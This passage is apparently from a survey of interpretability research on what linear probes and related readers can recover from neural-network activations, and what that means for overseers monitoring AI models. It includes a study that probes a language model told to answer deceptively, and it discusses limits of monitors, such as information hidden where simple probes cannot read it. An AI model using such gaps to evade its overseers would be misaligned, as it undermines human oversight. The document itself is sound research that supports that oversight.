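Linear probes can also detect broken rules. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, used them on Othello-GPT to separate legal from illegal moves and to distinguish three kinds of violation, such as playing on an occupied square. These probes need labelled examples, so for an overseer who has none, Cao and colleagues tried a detector based on how far the activations shift from one turn to the next. It flags a move if the shifts from that point on are unusually small compared with those before it. This detector picked up violations much less clearly than the probes did. Given one illegal and one legal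 move, it scored the illegal one higher about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Rofin and colleagues call a square on the Othello board useful if changing the colour of its disc would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. They trained a smaller Othello model and found that linear probes read useful squares better than useless ones at every layer. The gap widened in deeper layers.

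They then measured how much each route contributed. After training the model once and fitting probes, they retrained it from the same starting weights on the same data in the same order. At every step, they calculated how far each part of the update moved the probe's reading towards its final value. The table gives 95 per cent intervals for the totals. Only the signs and relative sizes matter, and a positive number means the route helped to build the feature.

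| Route | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning had no clear effect on the model's representation of the useless squares. The other two routes both helped to build it, and circuit sharing seems to have contributed most. This explains why the model represents these squares at all, and why it represents them less reliably than the others.

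The figures come from a single training run and cover only the 16 central squares, at every fourth move. Results for individual squares and moves were noisy. Blocking pre-caching made the whole board much harder to read, which supports the account, but it also made training unstable and the model worse at Othello.

### Does the board guide new learning?

A probe shows that the board is readable. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model relies on the board when it learns something new. The test, called the inductive bias probe, looks at how a model generalises from a few examples.

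1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1. Two games that reach the same board get the same label.
2. Train the model a little further on 100 labelled examples.
3. Record its predictions for other games.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

A model that generalises from the board should treat two games alike if they reach the same board, even if the moves came in a different order, and should treat different boards as unrelated. The first score measures how often the model's predictions agree for games with the same board, and the second measures how often they differ for games with different boards. For both, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model that always gave the same answer would do well on the first score and badly on the second.

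The transformer ranked a legal move first 99.9 per cent of the time, but scored only 0.703 and 0.624 on this test. A transformer with the same architecture but random starting weights scored 0.708 and 0.843. By this measure, learning Othello had not made the transformer any more likely to generalise from the board.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models were merging different boards that had the same legal moves, which next-token training permits. They trained models further to draw the board, and many wrong drawings had exactly the right set of legal moves. They also split the second score by whether the two boards had the same legal moves.

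| Model trained on Othello | Same board | Different boards | Different boards, same legal moves | Different boards, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.703 | 0.624 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.682 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.653 | 0.694 | 0.553 | 0.694 |
| LSTM | 0.563 | 0.610 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| RNN | 0.632 | 0.797 | 0.521 | 0.798 |

(The last four are other designs for processing sequences.)

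All five models were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the legal moves were the same, perhaps partly because such boards look more alike. But shared legal moves can't be the main reason for the low scores. Each model's overall score for different boards is almost identical to its score for boards with different legal moves, which implies that at most about 1 per cent of the pairs had the same legal moves. The models also confused many boards that next-token training requires them to separate.

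### How a board can be readable but have little influence

Vafa's results and the earlier probing results are compatible. A probe trained on many boards can find and amplify a faint signal, while a model learning from a few examples tends to rely on the most prominent signals.

Suppose a representation has two parts: a, which affects the legal moves, and b, which doesn't. Each is +1 or −1, but b appears at a tenth of the size, so Z = (a, 0.1b). A linear probe can read b perfectly by giving the second number a weight of 10. Now train a linear output, starting from zero weights, on just two examples: one where a and b are both +1 and the label is +1, and one where both are −1 and the label is −1. Either a or b would explain the labels. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of its input, so the output becomes proportional to

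a + 0.01b

On a new case where a is +1 and b is −1, it follows a. More training on the same two examples won't change this, but training on an example where a and b differ would.

The transformer's results are consistent with this. Its score for different boards rose only from 0.624 to 0.629 when the further training increased from 100 steps to 500, but from 0.363 to 0.853 when the number of examples increased from 10 to 500. An overseer who trains a monitor on a handful of labelled cases may have the same problem.

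The extra examples also lowered the score for games with the same board, from 0.862 to 0.578. This second kind of failure may come from the model keeping too much information. A transformer's activations usually identify the whole prompt, including the order of the moves, so the model can treat two games differently even when they end in the same position.

The test also penalises a model that represents the board one square at a time. Such a model would tend to predict similar labels for two boards that differ by one disc, but the test gives them unrelated ones. A low score for different boards therefore doesn't show that the model fails to represent the board.

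Training on Othello helped on more natural tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict which colour had more discs. The transformer already trained on Othello was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from random weights. When the task was to predict whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board, the figures were 96.5 and 85.5 per cent.

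### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test with planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a list of positions at regular intervals. It predicted held-out orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Newton's law gives the force between a sun and a planet as

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the model had organised its knowledge around this law, it should have needed few examples to learn to predict the force.

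They trained it further on the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They then trained it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of test systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. A simple method that worked from the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

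In the version that used thousands of systems, the force couldn't be calculated from the orbit alone, because it depends on the mass of the planet, m₂, and a light planet's mass hardly affects its path. Vafa and colleagues got around this by including two true forces from each test orbit in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and again got a nonsensical formula.

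Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa's team had tokenised the data. The team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Neighbouring bins started training with unrelated representations, so the model had to learn which positions were close together, which it did only roughly. A linear probe recovered a bin's position from its token's representation with an R² of 0.86, which is too imprecise for calculating distances well.

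Liu and colleagues trained new models on simpler orbits, using continuous coordinates and some added noise, and varied how many past positions each model received. With two positions, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999) but the shape of the orbit less well (about 0.9). With 100, R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the shape. The model given two positions seemed to calculate forces, as Newton did, while the one given 100 seemed to fit an ellipse and follow it, as Kepler did.

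Every sun in Liu's data had the same mass, so a planet's current position was enough to determine the force per unit of its mass. Both models received that information, but they differed in which quantity was easy to read from them. The force was harder to read from the model with the long view, but that model predicted more accurately, so an engineer who cared only about accuracy would choose it.

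### From small worlds to language models

The models in these experiments are small, and their worlds are simpler than language. The sources that Shai and colleagues used have three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They point out that a full belief state for a real board game would need more numbers than the model has activations at any position. The model would have to compress it, and their theory doesn't yet predict what it would discard.

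Some of the results carry over to larger models. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six openly available language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial sources. The models hadn't trained on these sources, so they had to work out the rules from the prompt. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of sources, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did, so the models held information that wasn't needed to predict the next token.

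The high scores overstate this somewhat, because for most families the probes also did surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before it. Balcells and colleagues then replaced the belief in the activations with a different one, and the models' predictions shifted to match. But every belief includes the next-token probabilities, and that part alone could have caused the shift. It is still unresolved whether the extra information affects later predictions, so an overseer could read it without knowing whether the model uses it.

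*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid a variable with eight states in realistic text. A model trained on the text tracked the correct beliefs about the variable, though less precisely than an ideal reader would. A control model that had seen the same eight states, but hadn't learned how one leads to the next, scored only about 0.08 lower in R². The probe was therefore mostly reading the topic of the recent text, and only a small part of what it read reflected the rules for moving between states.

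Rofin and colleagues tested their three routes on small language models trained on children's stories. Blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 but hardly affected how well probes could read parts of speech, which directly help to predict the next word. But in the middle layers, pre-caching contributed more than direct learning to a feature that recorded how far into the story a token was.

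The researchers couldn't retrain a large model, so for Gemma 2, which has about 2 billion weights, they removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. Features that mattered mostly for later tokens were often related to computer code. Surprisingly, they were less useful than other features for predicting several tokens ahead with a linear map. Much of what a model's activations reveal about tokens far ahead may be a by-product of predicting the next one.

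Othello is also a closed world, where almost any disc can affect the legality of some later move, so tracking the whole board reduces the model's errors on later tokens. An overseer of a language model, however, may want to know something that doesn't affect the rest of the text, such as, in some cases, whether a document in the prompt came from a stolen file. Researchers studying Othello also have the correct board for every position, so they can tell when a probe is wrong. Outside a synthetic world, somebody has to supply the correct labels, and nobody has them for many of the properties that matter most to an overseer.

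## What probes find in trained networks

Part of speech is one property for which many correct human labels exist. The Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English text, contains nearly a million words tagged with labels such as "noun" or "verb". Few overseers will care about these tags, but much of the argument about what a probe's success or failure shows comes from experiments with them.

### How a probe study runs

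The study by Hewitt and Liang (2019), *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, follows the usual procedure.

1. Choose a property and collect inputs with known values. Here the property is a word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, and the training set has 39,832 sentences.
2. Run the model on the inputs and record the activations at one layer. Hewitt and Liang used the first layer of ELMo, a language model that represents each word in the light of its sentence.
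3. Choose a class of readers. They compared linear probes with probes that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units.
4. Train the probe on some sentences and test it on others.
5. Run a control, which is a version of the experiment in which the probe should fail if the original result means what it seems to mean.

A linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the part-of-speech tags right, and a probe with one hidden layer got 97.3 per cent. But most words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe that can identify each word could memorise its usual tag, even if the representation contained nothing about grammar.

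### Random labels as a control

In Hewitt and Liang's control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. Because the tags are unrelated to grammar, the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. The linear probe scored 71.2 per cent on this task and the probe with a hidden layer scored 92.8 per cent.

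Selectivity is the gap between the real score and the control score. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the larger one, so the larger probe's success is weak evidence that the network encodes grammar. Shrinking the larger probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the control score to 80.6 per cent and left the real score almost unchanged. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by switching off random units during training, didn't consistently increase selectivity.

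Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer reached 96.6 per cent accuracy, slightly below the first layer, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

The control rules out only one shortcut, so a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property. For example, the probe for portable scanners was actually detecting disease. If every X-ray had a random scanner label, the probe would score about 50 per cent on new images, against 90 per cent with the real labels, so it would appear highly selective despite detecting the wrong property.

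A better control preserves the suspected shortcut and removes every other link between the inputs and the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that separate successful from failed hidden states in a model's written-out reasoning. Such a probe could score well just by detecting how far along the reasoning a state is, since some positions succeed more often than others. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Testing the scanner probe separately on images with and without the disease applies the same idea.

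Low selectivity is also ambiguous. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task scores dropped substantially when the probes read an untrained model, so these scores depend on how easily words can be identified from the representation as well as on the probe.

### Counting the effort

A probe's accuracy doesn't measure how many examples the probe needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this by treating a probe as a way to send a message. Alice has the activations and labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible.

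1. Alice sends the labels for the first 0.1 per cent of the words without any help, which costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, each.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on those labels.
3. Alice encodes the next batch using the probe's predictions. Each label costs as many bits as the probe's log loss on it, so a confident correct prediction is almost free.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

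The total is the description length. A probe that learns slowly adds a lot to this total before it becomes accurate, however good it is in the end. Voita and Titov applied this measure to Hewitt and Liang's tags, using a probe with two hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (words without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
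| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

Sending the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because a word's random tag never changes while its real tag depends on the sentence. The real tags still took far fewer bits to send. Description length also stayed stable across ten versions of the probe, whereas accuracy and selectivity depended on the probe's settings.

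This measure is often more relevant to an overseer. Someone with a few hundred labelled cases is still in the early part of Alice's transmission, where each label takes more bits to send, and can't train a probe to read a property that requires a million examples.

### The case for stronger probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue against preferring simple probes. A probe can, on average, only underestimate the mutual information I(M;Z), so the best-performing probe gives the closest estimate, however complex it is. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a probe succeeds because the representation encodes grammar or merely because the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because the two are no different in terms of mutual information.

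They also follow the argument to its awkward end, which is that activations that identify the sentence contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. So they measure a gain over a control function c, which here reduces the activations to the identity of the word:

gain = I(M;Z) − I(M;c(Z))

Comparing the estimate for BERT, a widely used language model, with a control that uses only the word itself shows how much information the surrounding sentence adds. For parts of speech, BERT beat the control in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it beat the control in all eleven, but by at most 12 per cent. Most of what earlier probes had found about parts of speech was apparently available from a list of words.

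The disagreement mostly goes away once the purpose of the probe is clear. To argue that a property is absent, an overseer needs the strongest probe available. A restricted probe's success and a short description length are better evidence that a monitor using little compute could read the property. To find out what the model itself has worked out, the overseer should subtract whatever a probe can get from the input alone.

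(The strongest probe isn't always the largest. In one test in *Refit the Probe* (2026), a linear probe scored 0.560 and a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525.)

### Features that the task doesn't need

Probes often find properties that training never rewarded. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes extracted such properties with high accuracy in controlled artificial tests. This doesn't show whether training changed how readable the properties were. Showing that would also require knowing how readable they were before training.

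In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of shapes with various textures and colours. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name either the shape, the texture or the colour while the other two features varied independently. To compare trained and untrained networks, they then fitted linear probes for all three features to the upper layers of the trained networks and of networks with random weights.

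Before any training, probes could read every feature above chance, and could read colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Training made the target feature easier to read, unless it was already perfectly readable. It partly suppressed the features the task didn't require, making them harder to read than before, though still above the chance rate of 14 per cent. An experimenter who looked only at the trained network might have wrongly concluded that it had learned to represent those features.

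Training sometimes made a feature harder to decode even though it was useful for the task. When colour and shape each fully predicted the label, AlexNet came to represent colour almost perfectly, but in some layers shape became harder to decode than in the untrained network. The feature that was easier to decode before training became the dominant one. An overseer could therefore probe the untrained network to forecast, roughly but with little computation, which information training may make harder to recover.

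A second experiment used strings of 32 bits. An easy feature depended linearly on the first 16 bits, and a hard feature was an exclusive-or on the others, which no linear classifier can compute from the input. The network relied more on the easy feature even when the easy feature agreed with the label only 80 per cent of the time and the hard one agreed 90 per cent of the time. Probes could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did hardly any better. When the network was not using a feature, probes could still read the individual bits that determined it with about 80 per cent accuracy.

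A probe can recover simple facts fairly well but do much worse on combinations of them. Suppose it reads each bit correctly 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. From those readings, it can tell whether two bits differ 68 per cent of the time, and whether the sum of four bits is odd only 56 per cent of the time. Many oversight properties are combinations of simpler facts, so they can become hard to recover even while those facts are still fairly clear.

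### Retraining the last layer

A more encouraging result comes from data with misleading correlations. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) uses Waterbirds, a set of composite images that a network must classify as waterbirds or landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images break this pattern, so a network can classify most training images correctly from the background alone.

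A network trained in the ordinary way was right 98.1 per cent of the time on average but only 74.9 per cent in its worst group, where each group is a combination of bird and background. Kirichenko and colleagues then froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 92.9 per cent, and the average fell to 94.2. On a task of recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where sex was the misleading cue, retraining raised accuracy in the worst group from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent.

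The new last layer is a linear probe for the correct label. Its success shows that the layers below had kept the information needed to recognise the bird, and that the old last layer had given too much weight to the background.

Waterbirds is a favourable case because the networks had already trained on ImageNet, which contains plenty of birds, and because the bird defines the label, so using it reduced the loss at least in the 240 exceptions. A further test removed both advantages. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a harder picture in its bottom half (a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck), which defined the label. In one version, the top half always matched the label during training, so the network could classify every training image without using the bottom half.

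A small network trained from scratch on that version followed the top half and scored zero in its worst group of test images. A new last layer could still recover the digits and the clothes with high accuracy, but not the cars and trucks. When the top half agreed in only 99 per cent of training images, accuracy on all three came close to that of a network trained on the bottom half alone. Even a few exceptions seem to greatly increase how much information about the bottom half the network keeps.

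Kirichenko and colleagues say their results add to Hermann and Lampinen's. They argue that a network can lose a predictive feature in constructed tasks, but that in many realistic tasks it keeps the feature and gives it too little weight. Overseers have less reason to be reassured, because the neglected feature was the right answer to the training task, and most properties they need to check are not.

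Retraining the last layer also has limits in large networks. Image classifiers tend to rely on texture when texture and shape conflict. An ordinary ImageNet network followed shape in 21.4 per cent of such cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0 per cent, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4 per cent.

### Simple features hide complex ones

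A feature can be easy to overlook even when it is perfectly readable and the network fully uses it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network on strings of 32 bits to give two answers at once. The easy answer was the value of a single bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The network learned both perfectly and got every new example right.

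They then looked at the layer just before the output and asked how much of the variation in its activations each feature accounts for. This is a probe in reverse, since it predicts the activations from the feature. With f(x) for the feature's value, Z(x) for the activations after subtracting their average, and W for the best linear prediction, the share is

R² = 1 − E‖W f(x) − Z(x)‖² / E‖Z(x)‖²

In *Representation biases*, the follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for around 5 per cent, although each determined one yes-or-no output through one linear layer.

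The gap arises partly because the network learns the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's share keeps growing while the network learns the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The gap also arises because a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, each with different intermediate results. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and counted all the variance related to the four relevant bits, the gap disappeared.

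Rarity has a similar effect. A feature present in 10 per cent of the examples accounted for less of the variance in the network's representations than an equally difficult one present in half of them, although the network computed both without error. Overseers often look for things that are both complicated and rare.

The pattern has exceptions. In ResNets trained to name colours, textures and shapes, shape accounted for the most variance, although it was the slowest feature to be learned. In the bit-string task, combining a common training method with moderate dropout slightly favoured the hard feature.

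A labelled probe can still detect the hard feature because it can amplify a faint signal, but methods that work without labels do poorly. Principal component analysis, a common first look at an unfamiliar network, finds the directions along which activations vary most. In this network, the first two components show two clusters that correspond to the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. Comparisons between networks are misleading in the same way, since a network trained on both features looks very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature.

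The hard feature's weak signal still controlled the output. Adding the average difference between "odd" and "even" activations flipped the hard answer without changing the easy one. Flipping the hard answer also took a smaller change in activations than flipping the easy one. This is expected, because a tenfold difference in variance is only about a threefold difference in distance.

Lampinen and colleagues add an extreme example from cryptography. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so a system can use a fact throughout a computation without any simple probe being able to find it. The method is slow, which may be one reason to expect trained networks to use more readable formats. Still, the example disproves the general claim that any information a system uses must be easy to read.

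### What a linear probe shows about format

When a linear probe recovers a property from a network's activations, researchers often take this as evidence that the network has organised its activations around that property. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that a linear probe can also succeed on a wide enough network with random weights. They encoded the two coordinates of a point in a square using 256 fixed waves and fed the result to a small network. A linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide.

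The reverse test predicts a network's activations from the coordinates. At a width of 1,024, the coordinates explained about 20 per cent of the variance in the untrained network's activations, 78 per cent in a network trained to output the coordinates, and 99 per cent when training also included weight decay. The ordinary probe score was close to perfect for all three. Kutluozen and colleagues applied the reverse test and two related tests to six image networks and found more structure than random weights produce but much less than a simple linear layout would have.

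Their reverse score is essentially the share of variance that Lampinen and colleagues measured. The hard feature in the bit-string network would score about 0.05, even though the network computes it perfectly and uses it to produce its output. So a low reverse score shows that a property doesn't dominate the activations, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that property.

A network can also represent a property in a definite format other than a single direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies in which language models represented the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. A linear probe can still identify the day, because each point on a circle lies further out than the others in some direction. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation makes sense only if it specifies the model,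 layer, dataset and definition of the property. One study they list found linear representations for relations common in text, such as the one between a country and its capital, but none for rarer ones, such as the one between a company and its chief executive.

Linear probes very often work on language models, and Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) offer a reason in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. Transformers pass much of their information through linear maps, including the final one that scores the next token. Such a map can extract a feature only if the feature lies along the same directions in every context, and a linear probe can use those directions too.

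They tested this by replacing the final linear map in a small transformer with a nonlinear one and training it on division in modular arithmetic, with 97 possible answers. In a typical run, the model answered about 95 per cent of new problems correctly, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20 per cent right. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those the probe succeeded too. The argument covers only features that a linear part of the model reads, so it doesn't apply to facts that the model reads nonlinearly or doesn't read at all.

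### Readable and used

Two studies from 2026 trace what a probe's reading is based on and check whether the model's output depends on it. Both break activations into sparse features (learned directions, only a few of which are active on any one input).

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that uses the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to predict whether a statement is true. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that learns directions in a model's activations from examples, gave them 16,384 such directions, called features. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

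Removing the features common to both lists changed the model's answer for 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed it for 6 per cent, and removing random features changed it for 1 per cent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

The gap is real but smaller than it looks, because the shared features were on the second list due to the answer's sensitivity to them. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2 per cent for shared features and 8.5 per cent for probe-only ones. The first ranking also ignored how strongly each feature fires, and a rarely active feature adds little to the probe's score however well it lines up with the probe. Intervening on the 16 features that contributed most to that score changed 17.6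 per cent of answers, against 6.1 per cent for the 16 that lined up best. The features that contribute most to this probe's score therefore have a fair amount of influence on the model's answers.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, used circuit tracing, which works backwards from a number to the features that produced it. Researchers normally trace the score of the next token, but Palit and colleagues also traced the score of a probe so they could compare the features behind the two scores. One kind of prompt quotes a toxic remark from a harassment report, and the model continues harmlessly with a word such as "removed".

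In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that fed only into a toxicity probe cut the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the model's next token. Removing the features that fed only into the next token changed that token every time but barely changed the probe's score, which was 101.8 afterwards. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features also changed the next token in a quarter of cases.

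By construction, these sets exclude the features that the probe and the token share. Removing those shared features cut the toxicity score to 36.5 and changed 38 per cent of tokens, so the two processes are only partly separate. The test also covers only a single token, and a model that has detected a toxic quotation might not use that information until a sentence later.

Removing one direction also doesn't settle whether a model needs a property, as the subtitle of *Refit the Probe* warns. The same information may lie in other directions, where a new probe would find it and later layers could too. The gap between how well a probe can read a property and how much the model uses it also depends on the model. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, two Llama models scored fairly high on both, but Qwen3 14B did not.

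### Erased, hard to read or unused

| Case | Can a reader recover it? | Does the output depend on it? | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, in a network trained to name colours (Hermann and Lampinen) | Above chance, but less well than before training | The task doesn't need it | Harder to read; partial erasure undecided |
| Exclusive-or feature that lost to an easier one (Hermann and Lampinen) | Barely, even with nonlinear probes | Little | Undecided between erased and hard to read |
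| Digit or garment, when the top half always agreed (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Yes | Very little | Unused, or nearly so |
| Car or truck, in the same test (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Not with high accuracy | Very little | Undecided between partly erased and hard to read |
| Bird, in Waterbirds (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, but too weakly | None of the three: readable and underused |
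| Oddness of four bits (Lampinen and colleagues) | Yes with labels; not from the top two components | Yes | Hard to read without labels |
| Modular division with a nonlinear output (Saurez and colleagues) | About 20% with a linear probe | Yes | Hard to read for linear probes |
| Features that line up only with a truth probe (Tiwari and colleagues) | Yes | Slightly | Mostly unused |
| Features that feed only a toxicity probe (Palit and colleagues) | Yes | Not for the next token | Unused there; later text undecided |

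No case in the table is proven erasure. In the two closest cases, the evidence is only that certain decoders failed to recover a feature. Hermann and Lampinen used just 512 examples for decoding in the bit-string task. More strings are easy to generate, and a larger test could show that the hard feature had survived, but further failures would not prove that it had been erased. Proof would require showing that inputs that differ in the feature produce the same activations, which Lorenzen and colleagues could check by counting in their rounded networks.

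## Comparing models before and after narrow training

Hermann and Lampinen found that training a network to name colours made shapes harder to read than they had been before any training. Their networks started from random weights, but developers often start with a network already trained on broad data (pretraining) and train it further on a narrower task (fine-tuning). An overseer can then apply the same kind of reader before and after fine-tuning. If the reader does worse afterwards, fine-tuning has either removed the fact or made it inaccessible to that reader.

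### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores how different each input seems from the training data and flags those that score above a threshold. Yang and colleagues tested such detectors on 11 image datasets that each cover a single domain, such as satellite photographs, colon tissue or playing cards. They held out a third of the classes in each dataset. For a network trained on satellite photographs of houses and factories, a satellite photograph of a forest belongs to an unfamiliar class in the same domain, while a handwritten digit comes from a different domain.

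They report the false-positive rate at 95 per cent. Set the threshold so that the detector catches 95 per cent of the unfamiliar inputs, then count the share of familiar inputs that it flags by mistake. A perfect detector scores 0 and one that guesses scores 95. (Many studies swap the roles, accepting 95 per cent of familiar inputs and counting the unfamiliar ones that slip through. Yang and colleagues remark that a filter that rejects 1 per cent of familiar images can't score below 1 per cent, which fits the definition given here. Lower is better either way.)

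| Network | What the detector uses | Unfamiliar classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen after pretraining | Nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbours | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Highest class probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |

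The figures are averages over ten of the datasets. "Highest class probability" flags an image when the classifier isn't confident of any class. "Nearest neighbours" measures how far an image's activations are from those of the most similar training images. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the image's activations are from the centre of the training activations, scaled by how much the training activations vary in each direction.

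The two DINOv2 rows are the closest thing here to a before-and-after test. Fine-tuning made the network much less useful for detecting images from other domains, even though a person could easily tell a digit from a tissue sample. But it also made unfamiliar classes easier to detect. Learning to distinguish several kinds of tissue apparently makes it easier to detect a new kind, so narrow training can damage one oversight property and improve another.

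### Domain feature collapse

Yang and colleagues explain the poor scores with a theorem. They split the input into class features, which determine the label, and domain features, which are independent of the class features. The domain is the same for every training image. They prove that if a representation Z is sufficient for the label Y and minimises the information-bottleneck objective, it carries no information about the domain features. All sufficient representations have the same I(Z;Y), so the objective favours the one with the lowest entropy, and any information about the domain would add entropy without helping to predict the label. This is Achille and Soatto's limit, where the representation holds only the information needed to predict the label. Yang and colleagues give the example of Barney, a purple cartoon dinosaur. If colour never helped to predict the label in training, a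 classifier might label Barney a dinosaur without representing his colour.

The theorem assumes full compression, which ordinary training doesn't enforce. Yang and colleagues accept this, but cite the 2017 information-plane study for the claim that some compression always occurs. The exact counts by Lorenzen and colleagues don't support that claim as a general rule.

Even full compression wouldn't guarantee that a network loses the information an overseer needs, because a representation is minimal only with respect to the training data. Let A be the diagnosis, and let B be 1 for an X-ray and 0 for anything else. Every training image has B = 1. Suppose one network's representation is always A, while another's is A when B is 1 and the number 2 when B is 0. On the training data, the two networks have the same loss, and their representations are identical, with the same entropy and zero bits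 about B. In use, only the second network's representation shows whether an image is an X-ray.

Neither the loss nor the compression term favours one of these networks over the other. The theorem therefore allows a network to confuse foreign images with familiar ones but doesn't require it to, so Yang and colleagues go too far in calling the collapse "inevitable". How a real network treats foreign images depends on other things, such as its architecture and starting weights.

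### What a poor detection score proves

To connect detection scores with information, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality. For a yes-or-no fact M and a reader that is wrong a fraction e of the time, it reduces to

H(e) ≥ H(M) − I(M;Z)

where H(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands one way with probability e. Suppose half of all inputs come from another domain, so that H(M) is 1 bit. If Z carries only 0.1 bits about which half an input belongs to, every reader will be wrong at least 32 per cent of the time. Conversely, a detector that is wrong only 5 per cent of the time proves that Z carries at least 0.71 bits.

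If a detector is wrong half the time, the inequality implies only that I(M;Z) is at least zero, which is always true. Z could still contain the whole bit in a form that this detector can't use. Yang and colleagues note that they didn't measure the information directly, and that detection might be poor even where a lot of domain information remains.

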